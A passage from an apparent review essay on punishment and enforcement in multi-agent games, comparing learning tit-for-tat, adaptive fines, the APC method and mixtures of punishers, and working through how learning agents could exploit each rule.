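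An algorithm can reach an equilibrium of the base game without meeting this condition. Two algorithms may settle on actions that are best responses to each other, even though one principal could have done better by submitting an algorithm that steered the other agent toward different actions. In the theft example, a principal whose opponent submits a learning victim should submit a thief that always steals.

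With those numbers, both stable pairings of thief and victim are learning equilibria if each principal can choose only between a rigid agent and a learner that gives in to a rigid opponent. Learning equilibrium alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the pairing without theft. Clifton and Riché propose that the principals first agree on a welfare function, which scores how good an outcome is for both sides together. In their experiments, they use the sum of payoffs. That sum is 0 for both pairings in the theft example, so the principals there would need a function that also accounts for fairness.

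Clifton and Riché's proposed algorithm divides time into blocks. It learns a policy in the first part of each block and uses that policy in the second. If the other agent cooperated throughout the previous block, it learns a cooperative policy. Otherwise, it learns a policy that punishes the other agent. Punishment lasts for one block unless the other agent deviates again. Permanent punishment would also deter deviations, but they wanted the algorithm to be forgiving.

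Clifton and Riché prove that two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium if each can verify whether the other is following the cooperative algorithm. The punished agent must earn less than it would have earned by cooperating, and the algorithms must learn both policies accurately enough as the blocks continue. The proof also assumes that no action has permanent consequences. Clifton and Riché call this assumption unrealistic for real-world agents and consider it perhaps the most important shortcoming of their framework.

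Defining payoff as the long-run average leaves another gap. An agent that defects for the first million rounds and then cooperates forever gets the same score as one that cooperated from the start. A principal that cares about early rewards could still gain by submitting an algorithm that exploits its partner for a limited time.

Clifton and Riché tested a family of algorithms they call L-TFT, for learning tit-for-tat, in experiments where agents could not inspect each other's algorithms. Each agent used a statistical test to judge whether the other's moves fitted a cooperative learner better than an unrestricted one. If they did not, the agent punished the other by minimising the other's reward. They ran each pairing ten times.

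Two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and to take only their own coins in the coin-collecting game. When L-TFT played against a naive learner that maximised its own reward, both ended up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the coin game, the naive learner earned less than it would have against another naive learner, but L-TFT also earned very little.

Punishment thus did not teach the naive learners to cooperate. It could still persuade the principal who chooses the algorithm to pick a cooperative one, because a cooperative algorithm earns −1 a round against L-TFT in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a naive learner earns −2. For this to work, the principal must know before the game starts what the other side will deploy.

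An agent might exploit L-TFT's test by defecting only a little more than a cooperative learner would. L-TFT repeatedly draws 20 moves at random from the last 200 and classifies the partner as not cooperating if fewer than about 5 per cent of these samples fit cooperation better. Suppose a cooperative learner would defect 5 per cent of the time and the partner defects 25 per cent. About 9 per cent of samples would contain two defections or fewer, which fits cooperation better, so the partner would pass. This assumes that L-TFT estimates both rates exactly.

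A stricter test would risk punishing cooperative agents by mistake. Clifton and Riché already needed considerable tuning to get the results they wanted, and in the coin game L-TFT could misclassify a different but equally cooperative route to a coin as defection.

Selection, rather than principals, can determine which learning rules agents use. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) let learning rules evolve according to their long-run payoffs and found that rules which maximise only the learner's own payoff are unstable in most classical two-player repeated games. An agent that always improves its own score against the current opponent may therefore lose out to one with a different objective, as the learning victim does against a rigid thief.

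### Escalation, cycles or a standoff

None of these models shows an arms race. Theft and retaliation settle into a standoff in which one side stays rigid and the other adapts to it. The sharing simulation also reaches a steady level of punishment. Without metapunishment, the norms game collapses because punishers have no response that benefits them once defection spreads. Cycles appear among the hubs in Mahmoud and colleagues' network.

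The models could hardly have produced escalation, because boldness and vengefulness are numbers between 0 and 1. Agents can raise or lower them but cannot invent a new way to defect or detect defection. After a few adaptations, they can only stop changing or return to values they have had before. The absence of escalation is therefore weak evidence about how agents with more freedom would behave.

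Learning algorithms leave far more room for each side to adapt to the other. A partner could learn to deviate just little enough to pass L-TFT's test, L-TFT could switch to a test that detects that pattern, and the partner could then benefit from a subtler deviation. Clifton and Riché did not test L-TFT against such a partner, only against copies of itself and naive learners.

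## Can punishment that adjusts to offenders prevent exploitation?

Adjustable punishment can prevent some of the exploitation that fixed rules allow, and punishers usually give up less of their own payoff to use it. But designers normally fix the rule for adjusting the punishment, so an agent may learn to manipulate it. If fines rise with the number of free-riders or with an agent's record, the agent benefits from keeping that number or record low. If punishers stop when punishment seems to have no effect, the agent benefits from not reacting to fines. The published tests mostly use free-riders that cannot plan either tactic.

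### Raising fines where free-riding spreads

Perc and Szolnoki (2012), in *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations*, simulated agents on a grid, in overlapping groups of five. Contributors start without punishing anyone. Each has a punishment level, which begins at zero and changes as follows:

1. When a contributor copies a free-rider, all remaining contributors in its groups raise their level by one.
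2. When free-riding does not spread, all contributors lower their level by one every second round, until they reach zero.
3. In each group, a contributor at level π takes πΔ/4 from every free-rider, where Δ sets the size of the steps, and pays α times that amount itself.

For comparison, the researchers ran a fixed rule with steady punishers, which always stay at level one.

| Multiplier | α | Δ | Steady punishers | Adjustable punishment |
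|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1 | 7.4 | Free-riders take over | Everyone contributes |
| 1.7 | 0.5 | 5 | Three strategies displace one another in a cycle | Everyone contributes |
| 4.5 | 2 | 1.8 | Punishers die out, and free-riders survive | Everyone contributes |

In the cycle, punishers displace free-riders, free-riders displace contributors that never punish (second-order free-riders), and those contributors displace punishers. Free-riders therefore always have someone to exploit. Under the adjustable rule, any contributor can start punishing when free-riding spreads nearby and stop once the threat passes. Punishment is then rare except along the borders between contributors and free-riders. There it also straightens ragged edges that would give free-riders more places to invade.

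Adjustable punishment helps less when punishers lose more by punishing. Without punishment, contributors survive only at multipliers above 3.74 and eliminate free-riders only above 5.49. When punishers lose as much as they take from offenders, adjustable punishment lets contributors survive at multipliers down to 2.48. When punishers lose twice as much as they take, contributors again need a multiplier of 3.74 to survive, but they can eliminate free-riders at 3.99 and above.

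The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fines' timing from the effect of their size. In the first setting, a steady punisher always takes 1.85 from a free-rider, while an adjustable one that has just seen three contributors switch takes 5.55. A steady fine of 5.55 might also have worked, at a higher cost.

The rule also responds only when another agent copies a free-rider. In the five-agent example, a learner that withholds everything would earn 34 every round without being fined, as long as no other agent imitated it. Strategies spread by imitation in this model, so a successful free-rider soon triggers punishment. If agents learned only from their own rewards, none would copy another and the fines would stay at zero.

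In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) tested punishers that double both the fine and its cost in any group where at least half the members contribute. These punishers competed on a grid against fixed punishers, free-riders and contributors that never punish. In a second version, punishers doubled the fine where contributors were in the minority. The first version eliminated free-riders at base fines 10 to 20 per cent lower than the second.

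Lee and colleagues describe this as a saving over uniform punishment, but the reported thresholds compare the two adjustable versions. The base fine also understates what free-riders pay. With a multiplier of 2.5 and a punishing cost of 0.4, the first version succeeded at a base fine of about 0.46, which doubles to 0.92 wherever contributors are in the majority. Free-riders could exploit this majority threshold if they coordinated. In a group of five where every contributor punishes this way, two free-riders each pay six times the base fine, while three each pay only twice as much as the base fine.

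### Raising fines for repeat offenders

Mahmoud and colleagues compared a fixed fine with experiential dynamic punishment, which multiplies a basic unit by the share and the number of an agent's recent violations. They used the norms game with metapunishment on a network with a few highly connected hubs.

With a fixed fine of 9, violations became rare and agents ended up with a probability of punishing between 0.4 and 0.7. The adjustable rule with a unit of 9 raised that probability to between 0.7 and 0.9. Violations were already rare, so the improvement was in how reliably agents enforced the norm. With a unit of 1, the adjustable rule still established the norm, but a fixed fine of 1 failed to. The adjustable rule gave similar results at every whole-number unit from 1 to 9, so a designer has less need to guess the right fine.

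For example, if an agent has two neighbours who always see and punish its violations, and each charges a fixed fine of 1, the agent loses 2 per violation, less than the 3 it gains. Under the adjustable rule, two violations in a row give it a record of two out of two, and each neighbour then fines it 2, for a total of 4. An offender's penalty therefore grows until it exceeds the gain, as long as the same neighbours see enough of its violations.

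Adjustable fines were sometimes much heavier than fixed ones. With a unit of 9, fines for violations reached about 54 and fines for failing to punish reached 180, before both fell as agents changed their behaviour. With a unit of 1, the peaks were about 12 and 60, but agents took longer to establish the norm. The punisher's loss stayed at 2 regardless of the size of the fine. If punishers lost a third of each fine's value, as in the five-agent example, they would lose 18 when imposing a fine of 54.

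The comparison with a fixed fine does not test the rule against agents that time their violations to exploit the punishers' limited memory. The same escalation could also apply to agents that repeatedly file false reports.

### One fine for the whole population

Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, adjust a single fine to the total number of defectors. Their agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs, in which mutual cooperation earns 3 each and defecting against a cooperator earns 5. After each round, the Dynamic Adaptation Heuristic changes the fine by 0.1:

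- It raises the fine if the number of defectors has not fallen and is above a tolerated level.
- It lowers the fine if the number has fallen or is below that level.

With a fixed fine of 5, agents punished 4.87 times a round on average, for a total of 24.4. With the heuristic they punished 2.11 times, for a total of 10.9, a saving of 55 per cent. Villatoro and colleagues also tested what they call sanctions, which combine the fine with a message that the offender has broken a norm. The heuristic reduced the total there from 7.9 to 4.3, or by 46 per cent. (The paper's text puts the savings at 66 and 56 per cent, which do not match its own averages.)

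The average fine for punishment without a message was slightly higher under the heuristic, at 5.16. Villatoro and colleagues attribute this to a cycle in which the fine falls as cooperation spreads, defection becomes profitable again, and defectors return and push the fine back up. Defecting against a cooperator that punishes is profitable once the fine drops below 2. A fine that starts at 5 reaches that point after 30 quiet rounds.

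A group of free-riders could bring the fine down while continuing to defect, although nobody tested such a group. If their number stays below the tolerated level, the fine keeps falling while they defect in every round. Even with no tolerance, ten agents could all defect in one round, then have one more of them cooperate each round until only one defects, and start again. The fine would rise once and fall nine times every ten rounds, so it would drop from 5 to 2 in about 40 rounds, although an average of 5.5 agents would defect per round.

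Villatoro and colleagues introduced new free-riders suddenly. Cooperation survived 200 of them when agents used sanctions, which combine punishment with a message, but 100 ended it when agents used punishment alone. The heuristic for adjusting punishment was active in both cases, so the experiment measures the effect of the message. But these agents have a built-in drive to follow norms they recognise, and an agent that only maximised its payoff would ignore the message.

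Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, give a mathematical reason to expect incomplete cooperation from rules of this kind. In their model, x is the share of cooperators, and punishment intensifies when x is below

1 / (1 + θ)

and relaxes when x is above it. Here θ measures how strongly cooperators reduce enforcement relative to how strongly defectors increase it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation is never stable, because punishment weakens as cooperation spreads until defection is profitable again. If the population settles at a mixture, the share of cooperators is exactly 1 / (1 + θ), or half when θ is 1 and 91 per cent when θ is 0.1.

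Punishment that adjusts to offenders may not produce steady cooperation. Ke and colleagues set θ at 1 and varied how accurately enforcement penalised defectors and compensated cooperators. At low accuracy, everyone could end up defecting under maximum punishment. At intermediate accuracy, cooperation and punishment rose and fell in cycles. Half the population cooperated steadily, but only at high accuracy. Each agent in the model either always cooperates or always defects, so the cycles can arise without free-riders planning ahead.

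### A regulator that learns

Punishers could learn how to adjust instead of following a formula. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman used reinforcement learning to train a regulator to limit how much five players could take from a shared resource. The regulator could also change the fine multiplier, which set how heavily players were fined for exceeding the limit. The players also learned, and they could see the current limit and multiplier. The regulator's reward was the players' combined consumption.

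The first experiment varied how often the regulator could change the norm. Updates every 50 or 100 steps led to higher consumption than updates every 200 or 500. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so a regulator that updated every 500 steps acted no more than twice. Under that schedule, a player that found a gap just after an update could exploit it on 100 turns before the norm changed, compared with ten turns when updates came every 50 steps.

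Frequent updates did not guarantee stable results. With updates every 50 steps, consumption reached about 600,000 per episode. The resource can yield about 750,000 per episode at half its capacity, where it regrows fastest. After roughly 4,000 episodes, consumption dropped by a third, and Cheang and colleagues suspect that unstable training was the cause.

The second experiment fixed the fine multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 and let the regulator set only the limit. Players did better with multipliers of 2 and 3. As long as the regulator could change the limit, these heavier fixed multipliers worked about as well as letting it choose the multiplier too. All five players shared one policy, which left little room for one of them to learn to overconsume while the others held back.

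### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

Tang and colleagues developed Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), in which each agent adjusts its punishment of every other agent separately. APC first trains a neural network called the defection predictor, which gives each possible action of another agent a higher probability the more that action reduces the punisher's reward. The training objective also favours spreading probability over many actions, so that the predictor does not settle too early on one.

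If the other agent has k possible actions, an action counts as a defection when its probability σ(a) is above 1/k. The intensity of punishment is then

w = σ(a) / (highest probability of any action)

and zero for actions at or below 1/k. The most harmful action therefore draws the full fine. The target loses w times a basic fine, and the punisher pays w times a basic cost. Once the predictor has been trained, it stays fixed while agents learn how to act.

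The agent then decides how likely it is to punish by checking whether the target's defections have declined. It divides time into windows of equal length. A window counts as ineffective if the target's rate of defection is above a small tolerance and has either not fallen since the previous window or stayed close to its earlier average. The first two windows, numbered 0 and 1, count as effective by default. From window 2 on, the probability of punishing in window m is

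p = 1 − (number of ineffective windows so far) / (m − 1)

Tang and colleagues tested APC in a repeated public goods game and four games in which agents move around a grid. The table gives the group's total reward in the grid games. In one ablation (a test that removes part of a method), the researchers replaced the trained predictor with a random network. In the other, they removed adaptive probability ("APr") by fixing the probability of punishing at 1.

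| Game | Agents | The tempting action | Full APC | Random predictor | Probability always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | Taking the partner's coins | 24.63 | 0.01 | 24.62 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | Leaving others to clear the snow | 119.62 | 31.80 | 119.46 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | Hunting hares alone instead of stags together | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
| Foraging | 12 | Picking forbidden berries, which permanently devalues the rest | 439.28 | 60.65 | 438.76 |

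The predictor was essential, but the adaptive probability changed total reward by less than 0.2 per cent in every game. Because agents in these experiments trained against copies of themselves, they soon learned to avoid fines, which left little ineffective punishment to cut. Without the adaptive probability, the method is close to a fixed rule, since the trained predictor no longer changes.

APC did better than seven other methods. In four of them, punishment was just another action agents could choose: independent learners, learners that anticipate each other's learning (LOLA), learners rewarded for influencing others (SI), and D3C, which mixes the agents' rewards. D3C came closest to APC in the Coin Game and Snowdrift, but fell below independent learners in Foraging. Two more methods, LPOLA and CNM, gave agents artificial rewards for punishing. In the Coin Game, agents using CNM ended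 up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. The seventh, RL Punish, trained a separate punishment network to maximise the group's reward, but failed to stop the selfish behaviour. None of these comparisons tests APC against a well-chosen fixed fine; the ablation is the nearest substitute.

In a further test with partial contributions, apparently of a tenth and a fifth of the endowment, the predictor assigned 79 and 70 per cent of the full fine respectively, and it assigned no fine for full contribution. But the rule may let larger partial contributions go unpunished. If training reaches the exact optimum, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−r/λ), where r is the punisher's reward and λ is the weight on spreading probability across actions. In the five-agent example, with contributions from 0 to 10, each extra unit adds 0.6 to the punisher's reward, so the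 probability falls exponentially as the contribution rises.

The average height of such a curve exceeds its height at the midpoint. The average probability is 1/11, so the probability of contributing 5 is below 1/11 for any value of λ. An agent could contribute half its endowment without being fined and earn 32 instead of 30. The published test could not reveal this gap because it offered no contribution level between a fifth of the endowment and all of it.

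### Waiting until punishers give up

The adaptive probability has a different weakness. Suppose an agent withholds everything in every round. Its rate of defection never falls, so every window after window 1 counts as ineffective. By window m there have been m − 2 ineffective windows, and the probability of punishment is

1 − (m − 2)/(m − 1) = 1/(m − 1)

It falls to 0.25 in window 5 and 0.1 in window 11.

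Tang and colleagues' public goods game is the five-agent example with an endowment of 1 instead of 10, and a fine of 0.7. Scaled to an endowment of 10, the fine is 7 from each punisher, or 28 from all four. An agent gains 4 by withholding everything, so withholding is profitable when the probability of punishment is below one seventh, which happens from window 9. If the punishers keep contributing and updating their probabilities by the same rule, the agent recovers its early losses in window 44 and then gains nearly 4 a round.

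It could do better by using the rule's definition of an ineffective window. Windows 0 and 1 count as effective whatever happens, so violating in them is a waste. After that, one violation per window is enough to make the window ineffective, as long as the rate is above the tolerance and does not fall. Suppose windows last 20 rounds and the tolerance is below one violation in 20. The agent could then proceed as follows:

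1. It contributes everything in windows 0 and 1.
2. In windows 2 to 8, it withholds everything in one round per window. It gains 28 and loses an average of 72.6 in fines, so it ends up 44.6 behind.
3. From window 9, it withholds everything in every round. It gains 10 in that window, 17.8 in the next and 24 in window 11, which puts it ahead.

A far-sighted learner could therefore profit by waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per round, this plan yields a small net gain if the agent makes its single violations in the last round of each window. With a factor of 0.9, the early losses outweigh the later gains. If the probability of punishment stayed at 1, the agent would lose 24 on every violation and gain nothing by waiting.

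Training APC agents against one another was unlikely to reveal this plan. At the start of training, a violation is certain to be punished, so each small change that reduces violations improves the agent's reward. To discover the plan, an agent would have to violate at a loss through several windows. It would also have to keep track of the windows, but the policy network chooses actions based on what the agent observes around it. The proof that APC agents converge to cooperation has the same limitation, because it assumes that every other agent always punishes when it calculates the offender's fine.

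Tang and colleagues tested APC against agents programmed to defect forever, and punishment became less frequent, as the formula predicts. They count this as a success because the punisher stops wasting its reward on an opponent that will not change. Opponents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, moved towards cooperation, which shows that APC can teach a learner to comply. However, nobody trained an opponent specifically to find the best response to APC's practice of punishing persistent defectors less often.

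### Lower costs, weaker commitment

A punisher that gives up avoids a large and possibly pointless expense. Over 50 windows against an agent that always free-rides, an APC punisher imposes on average as many fines as constant punishment would in about 6.5 windows. The punisher pays as much for each fine as the target loses, so in the scaled example one that never gave up would spend 7 a round without changing the agent's behaviour.

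Victims who make this saving are less committed to punishing, and in Morris and colleagues' theft game, that commitment makes rigid victims worth leaving alone. *Outlearning extortioners*, a study of repeated two-player games, notes that people can have a similar problem, as some players who refuse unfair demands eventually stop punishing the player that makes them, for instance when they know that it is a pre-programmed computer. Giving up makes sense against a program that cannot learn, but a learning opponent can gain by acting as if it were such a program.

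APC could keep most of its saving by setting a minimum probability of punishment. With four punishers, a minimum of 0.2 would fine an agent that withheld everything 5.6 on average, so waiting would no longer be profitable. Each punisher would spend an average of 1.4 a round on a free-rider that never changed, instead of 7. If only one agent punished, however, the minimum would have to exceed 0.57. A designer choosing the minimum therefore has to know how much free-riding gains and how many agents will punish, which is much of the information that adjustable punishment was meant to make unnecessary.

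## Does a mixture of different punishers resist exploitation better?

Punishers could use different formulas and observe different things, so an agent that finds a gap in one punisher's rule would still have to deal with the others. No published work appears to propose this as a defence against exploitation or to test it against agents that learn. In the five-agent example, a mixture of punishers can close a gap, but a well-chosen uniform rule can usually close it too. Several evolutionary simulations include more than one type of punisher, but their free-riders copy more successful agents instead of looking for gaps.

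A simpler mixture appears in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, a 1996 paper about systems in which a designer controls only some of the agents. Some of the controlled agents only obey a rule, while others also punish violators. Punishers need more complex programs because they have to detect violations and switch strategies, so the designer wants as few as possible. Suppose agents meet in pairs, and a violator gains 4 from an agent that only obeys but loses 2 to a punisher. Violators then gain on average unless at least two thirds of the agents punish. If a violator loses 8 instead, one third is enough. This mixture saves programming effort but doesn't make the rule harder to learn.

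### Punishers with different thresholds

In this example, the four punishers have thresholds of 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, and each fines an agent 1.5 for contributing less than its threshold. The table compares this mixture with two uniform rules. Each figure is the agent's gain or loss relative to contributing everything.

| Contribution | Mixed thresholds | All four at 5 | All four at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
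| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −5 |
| 5 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −3 | −3 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The agent contributes exactly 5 when there is a single threshold of 5, as in the earlier example, but does best to contribute everything when the thresholds are mixed. This is because each further 2.5 units it withholds gains it 1 but brings in another punisher, who takes 1.5. The mixture works like a fine of 0.6 per missing unit, except that the fine rises in steps.

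A uniform threshold of 10 is the same as the earlier flat fine for any shortfall, which deters free-riding even if one punisher stops. A designer who can set every threshold at 10 therefore does not need a mixture, which is more fragile. With a mixture, the agent can gain 1 by contributing 7.5 if the strictest punisher stops, or gain 0.5 by contributing 5 if the punisher with a threshold of 7.5 stops.

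The mixture is better when strict punishment is costly. For example, an agent that contributes 9 by mistake loses 6 in fines under the uniform threshold of 10, and the punishers spend 2 to fine it. With mixed thresholds, the agent loses 1.5 and the strictest punisher spends 0.5.

A mixture of punishers may also be easier for a learner to obey. Under the uniform threshold of 10, an agent that starts at 0 and only tries contributions within three units of its current one stays at 0, because everything within its reach earns less than contributing nothing. With mixed thresholds, it can move from 0 to 3, then to 5, 8 and 10, and its payoff rises each time.

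A mixture can also help a designer who doesn't know which threshold is right. Suppose the designer draws thresholds at random between 0 and 10. If all four punishers share one draw, the agent contributes exactly that amount and gains 2 on average. If each punisher has its own draw, the highest of the four thresholds averages 8, and the agent gains only about 0.9 from its best response. However, an agent that keeps meeting the same four punishers can still learn their thresholds.

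If the agent instead meets new punishers every round and can't see their thresholds in advance, it loses 0.6 on average for each unit it withholds and gains only 0.4, so it does best to contribute everything. Most of the benefit of a mixture therefore comes from the agent's uncertainty about which punishers it will meet.

Different formulas can compensate for each other in a similar way. In the earlier example of a fine that rises with the square of the shortfall, four punishers together charged 0.06w² for a shortfall of w, so small shortfalls were profitable. If two of the four instead charge a flat 1.5 each for any shortfall, an agent that withholds 3 units gains 1.2 but is fined 3.27, and one that withholds everything gains 4 but is fined 6. Neither pair alone would deter total free-riding. Four flat punishers would also work, so this mixture is useful mainly to a designer who doesn't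 know which of the formulas has a gap.

### Punishers that see different things

Differences in what punishers observe help only if the punishers share their observations. Suppose each of the four notices a violation half the time and, when it does, fines the agent 1.5. The expected fine is 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3, whether the punishers notice violations independently or all notice the same ones. That is less than the 4 that an agent gains by withholding everything.

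Now suppose all four punish whenever any of them sees a violation. If their sightings are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 93.75 per cent. The expected fine rises to 0.9375 × 6 = 5.625, which is enough to deter the agent. If they all notice the same violations, sharing sightings gives them no new information and the expected fine stays at 3.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If each punisher wrongly sees a violation in 2 per cent of the rounds in which an agent complies, the group punishes the compliant agent in about 8 per cent of rounds, for an average fine of 0.47 per round. A violator still pays about 5.2 more than a complier, so the fines still deter violations. They stop doing so once each punisher's error rate passes about 7.6 per cent.

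Spreading punishers across different rounds can make free-riding worse if they don't share what they see. Suppose all four punishers watch only odd rounds. The agent contributes in those rounds, where the fine for withholding would be 6, and withholds in even rounds, where there is no fine. If two punishers switch to even rounds, the fine is 3 in every round, so the agent always withholds. Its average gain falls from 2 to 1 a round, but the group loses all of the agent's contributions instead of half. If the two pairs shared their sightings, the fine would be 6 in every round and the agent would always contribute.

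Acting on any sighting makes a fine more likely, unlike averaging assessments as in Mahmoud and colleagues' network, but both methods depend on honest reports.

### Punishers that differ in frequency or severity

*Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2015) simulates six classes of contributor, which punish free-riders with a probability of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. Agents sit on a grid in overlapping groups of five. If any contributor in a group punishes, every free-rider there loses a fixed amount, and those who punished split a cost equal to the total fines.

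At a multiplier of 3.5 and a fine of 0.42, contributors that punished 60 per cent of the time lost to free-riders, even when the contributors started in the majority. Contributors that always punished won from a starting share of 8 per cent. When each of these two classes started with a quarter of the grid, the free-riders died out and the 60 per cent class still held almost half the grid. It had lost ground slowly enough for the constant punishers to eliminate the free-riders before it disappeared. Contributors that punished 40 per cent of the time lost ground too fast and died out.

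The mixture also made the size of the fine matter less. When all contributors punish with the same probability, cooperation first rises with the fine and then falls, because each fine costs the punisher as much as it takes from the punished player. With six classes, cooperation only rises. Some classes can't survive heavy fines, but others can, and selection favours those, so a designer doesn't have to know in advance which they are.

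Diversity among punishers doesn't always last. At a multiplier of 4 and a fine of about 0.2, only the 60 per cent class survived, alongside free-riders. Chen and colleagues explain that a class too weak to eliminate free-riders quickly has time to displace the other classes, whereas other classes survive alongside one that eliminates free-riders quickly.

In *A double-edged sword*, Perc and Szolnoki (2015) varied the severity of punishment in an inspection game. Criminals take a fixed amount from ordinary people, who neither commit crimes nor punish. Punishers pay to inspect everyone they meet and earn a reward when they meet a criminal. In the uniform version, every punisher fines criminals 1. In the mixed version, light, medium and heavy punishers impose a third, two thirds or all of that fine, and their costs and rewards are scaled in the same proportions.

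The mixture reduced second-order free-riding, because ordinary people survived only in a much narrower range of temptation to commit crime. There were also more punishers across nearly the whole range. But the share of criminals fell only where temptation was low. Over a large part of the range, the share was higher than under uniform punishment, and neither version eliminated crime.

Runs with only light and medium punishers show why:

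| Temptation | Punishers that survived | Final share of criminals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Light | About 46% |
| 0.7 | Light and medium | About 27% |
| 0.9 | Medium | About 40% |

At a temptation of 0.5, medium punishers could have eliminated the criminals, but light punishers spent less and displaced the medium punishers first. The light punishers were then too weak to eliminate the criminals themselves. At 0.7, both types of punisher survived. Medium punishers reduced the criminals' payoff, while light punishers kept a better payoff of their own, and crime fell to its lowest level in the three runs. In the full model too, crime could fall as temptation rose, but only while more than one type of punisher survived.

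In the mixed population, equal numbers of light, medium and heavy punishers impose two thirds of the full fine on average, while every punisher in the uniform population imposes the full fine. Some of the extra crime in the mixed population may therefore come from weaker punishment rather than from diversity. Giving both populations the same average fine would test the effect of diversity more directly.

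In *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators* (Battu, 2021), the punishers' own standards evolve. Each of 100 agents has a threshold, roughly the number of donations it must see in the previous round before it is likely to donate. Agents later meet in random pairs, and each is more likely to punish the other if the other's threshold is higher than its own. An agent's risk of punishment therefore rises with the number of agents more cooperative than itself, much as the total fine rises in steps when thresholds are mixed.

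When agents could punish after every generation and a penalty took 3 from its target, the average threshold ended at about 8, so most agents donated readily. With a penalty of 0.9, it ended at about 17. Halving the opportunities to punish raised these averages to 14 and 32. The population kept a range of thresholds, and Battu concludes that occasional free-riders need less punishment than persistent ones. But punishers in this model respond directly to another agent's inherited threshold, so free-riders cannot disguise themselves. A real punisher would have to infer the threshold from behaviour.

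### Punishers of unequal strength or cost

de Weerd and Verbrugge (2011), in *Evolution of altruistic punishment in heterogeneous populations*, separated two ways in which punishers can be unequal. Differences in how much a punisher takes from its target had little or no effect on whether cooperation stabilised. Differences in what punishing costs the punisher made cooperation easier to maintain. Fewer punishers were needed, and most belonged to the class that could punish cheaply. The benefit was greater if the cheap punishers were also the strong ones.

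Weak punishers that gave up little payoff to punish made cooperation harder to maintain in an infinite population where anyone could meet anyone, but not in a spatially structured one. The result for the infinite population fits the inspection game, where light punishers could drive out more effective ones. The spatial result suggests that structure can sometimes protect strong punishers from competitors that give up less to punish, although it did not always do so on Perc and Szolnoki's grid.

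The five-agent example suggests why differences in strength alone matter little. Two punishers who each fine 2.5 and two who each fine 0.5 fine a free-rider 6 in total, the same as four who each fine 1.5. The unequal group is less reliable, however, because if one of its strong punishers stops, the total falls to 3.5 and free-riding becomes profitable. The equal group still deters free-riding after losing any one member.

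Unequal costs can also help people decide who should punish. In one laboratory experiment, groups of four played a game in which one member could steal half of what each of the others had. Any of the three victims could pay to restore everyone's money. In some groups the price was the same for all three victims, and in others it was slightly lower for one "strong" member. The strong member was much more likely to act than the others.

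When restoring the money cost less than the punisher got back, groups with a strong member punished 81 per cent of thefts, and equal groups punished 73 per cent. Exactly one person punished in 66 per cent of cases in groups with a strong member, compared with 50 per cent in equal groups. When punishment also penalised the thief, the theft rate was 21 per cent in groups with a strong member and 39 per cent in equal groups. The inequality solved a coordination problem, since one punisher was enough and the victims could guess who it would be. It would also make the group easier to exploit for a free-rider that could deceive or intimidate that person.

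Human groups are usually mixtures. Albrecht, Kube and Traxler (2018) classified 628 people by how they cooperate and how they punish. The two patterns matched for most people, but a sizeable share of free-riders punished other free-riders, and some people who cooperated when others did never punished. In a further experiment, people who punish free-riders were important for achieving cooperation. This is evidence that the mix of types in a group affects cooperation, but it doesn't show that a more varied group does better than one made up entirely of people who punish free-riders.

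### Punishers that cover different groups

Punishers may also differ in whom they are willing to punish. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a large population with two parts, in which contributors fine only free-riders from the other part. Feng and colleagues report that this arrangement can promote cooperation better than having everyone punish everyone, when fines and costs are the same on both sides.

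Their equations for an infinite population give the opposite result when the two parts are equally large and individual fines and costs are the same. In random groups of five, an agent meets on average only two members of the other part. If each of them fines it 1.5, withholding everything gains it 4 and loses it only 3. If each fine takes 3 from the target and 1 from the punisher, contributors do better than free-riders once they make up half of an undivided population, but in the divided population they have to make up three quarters.

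The reported advantage seems to come partly from how the comparison counts contributors. Feng and colleagues find that the divided population does better at multipliers above 3.5, although the abstract places the advantage at low multipliers. At exactly 3.5, the divided and undivided populations need the same share of contributors if only one part of the divided population is counted, as a share of the whole population. If both parts are counted, the divided population needs twice as many contributors.

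Calculations for finite populations, where chance plays a part, give the arrangement more support. Cooperation was more common in the divided population when fines were small relative to the cost of punishing and less common when they were large, but total payoffs were higher throughout. Contributors in the divided population punish only about half of the free-riders they meet, so they spend less on punishment. When punishment is too weak to be worth its cost, this saving may explain both the greater cooperation and the higher payoffs. Feng and colleagues argue that lower costs are not the whole explanation.

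Unequal enforcement did more damage. When contributors in one part of the population imposed lower fines, cooperation collapsed from a starting point at which it had previously survived. The other part's fines were not raised to compensate, so weaker punishment overall may explain the collapse. Still, unequal fines can leave free-riding profitable for some agents even when the average fine would deter it. Suppose contributors in one half of the population fine 3 each and those in the other half fine 1.5, so that free-riders lose an average of 6 in the first half and 3 in the second. The mean loss of 4.5 exceeds the gain of 4 from free-riding, but agents in the second half can still profit from it.

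### A stable mixture is still a fixed rule

If an agent faces the same four punishers every round, their combined fine is a single function of its contribution, even if each punisher uses a different formula. A learner can find the best response by trial and error, just as it would if the punishers were identical. Whether it can profit depends on the combined fine.

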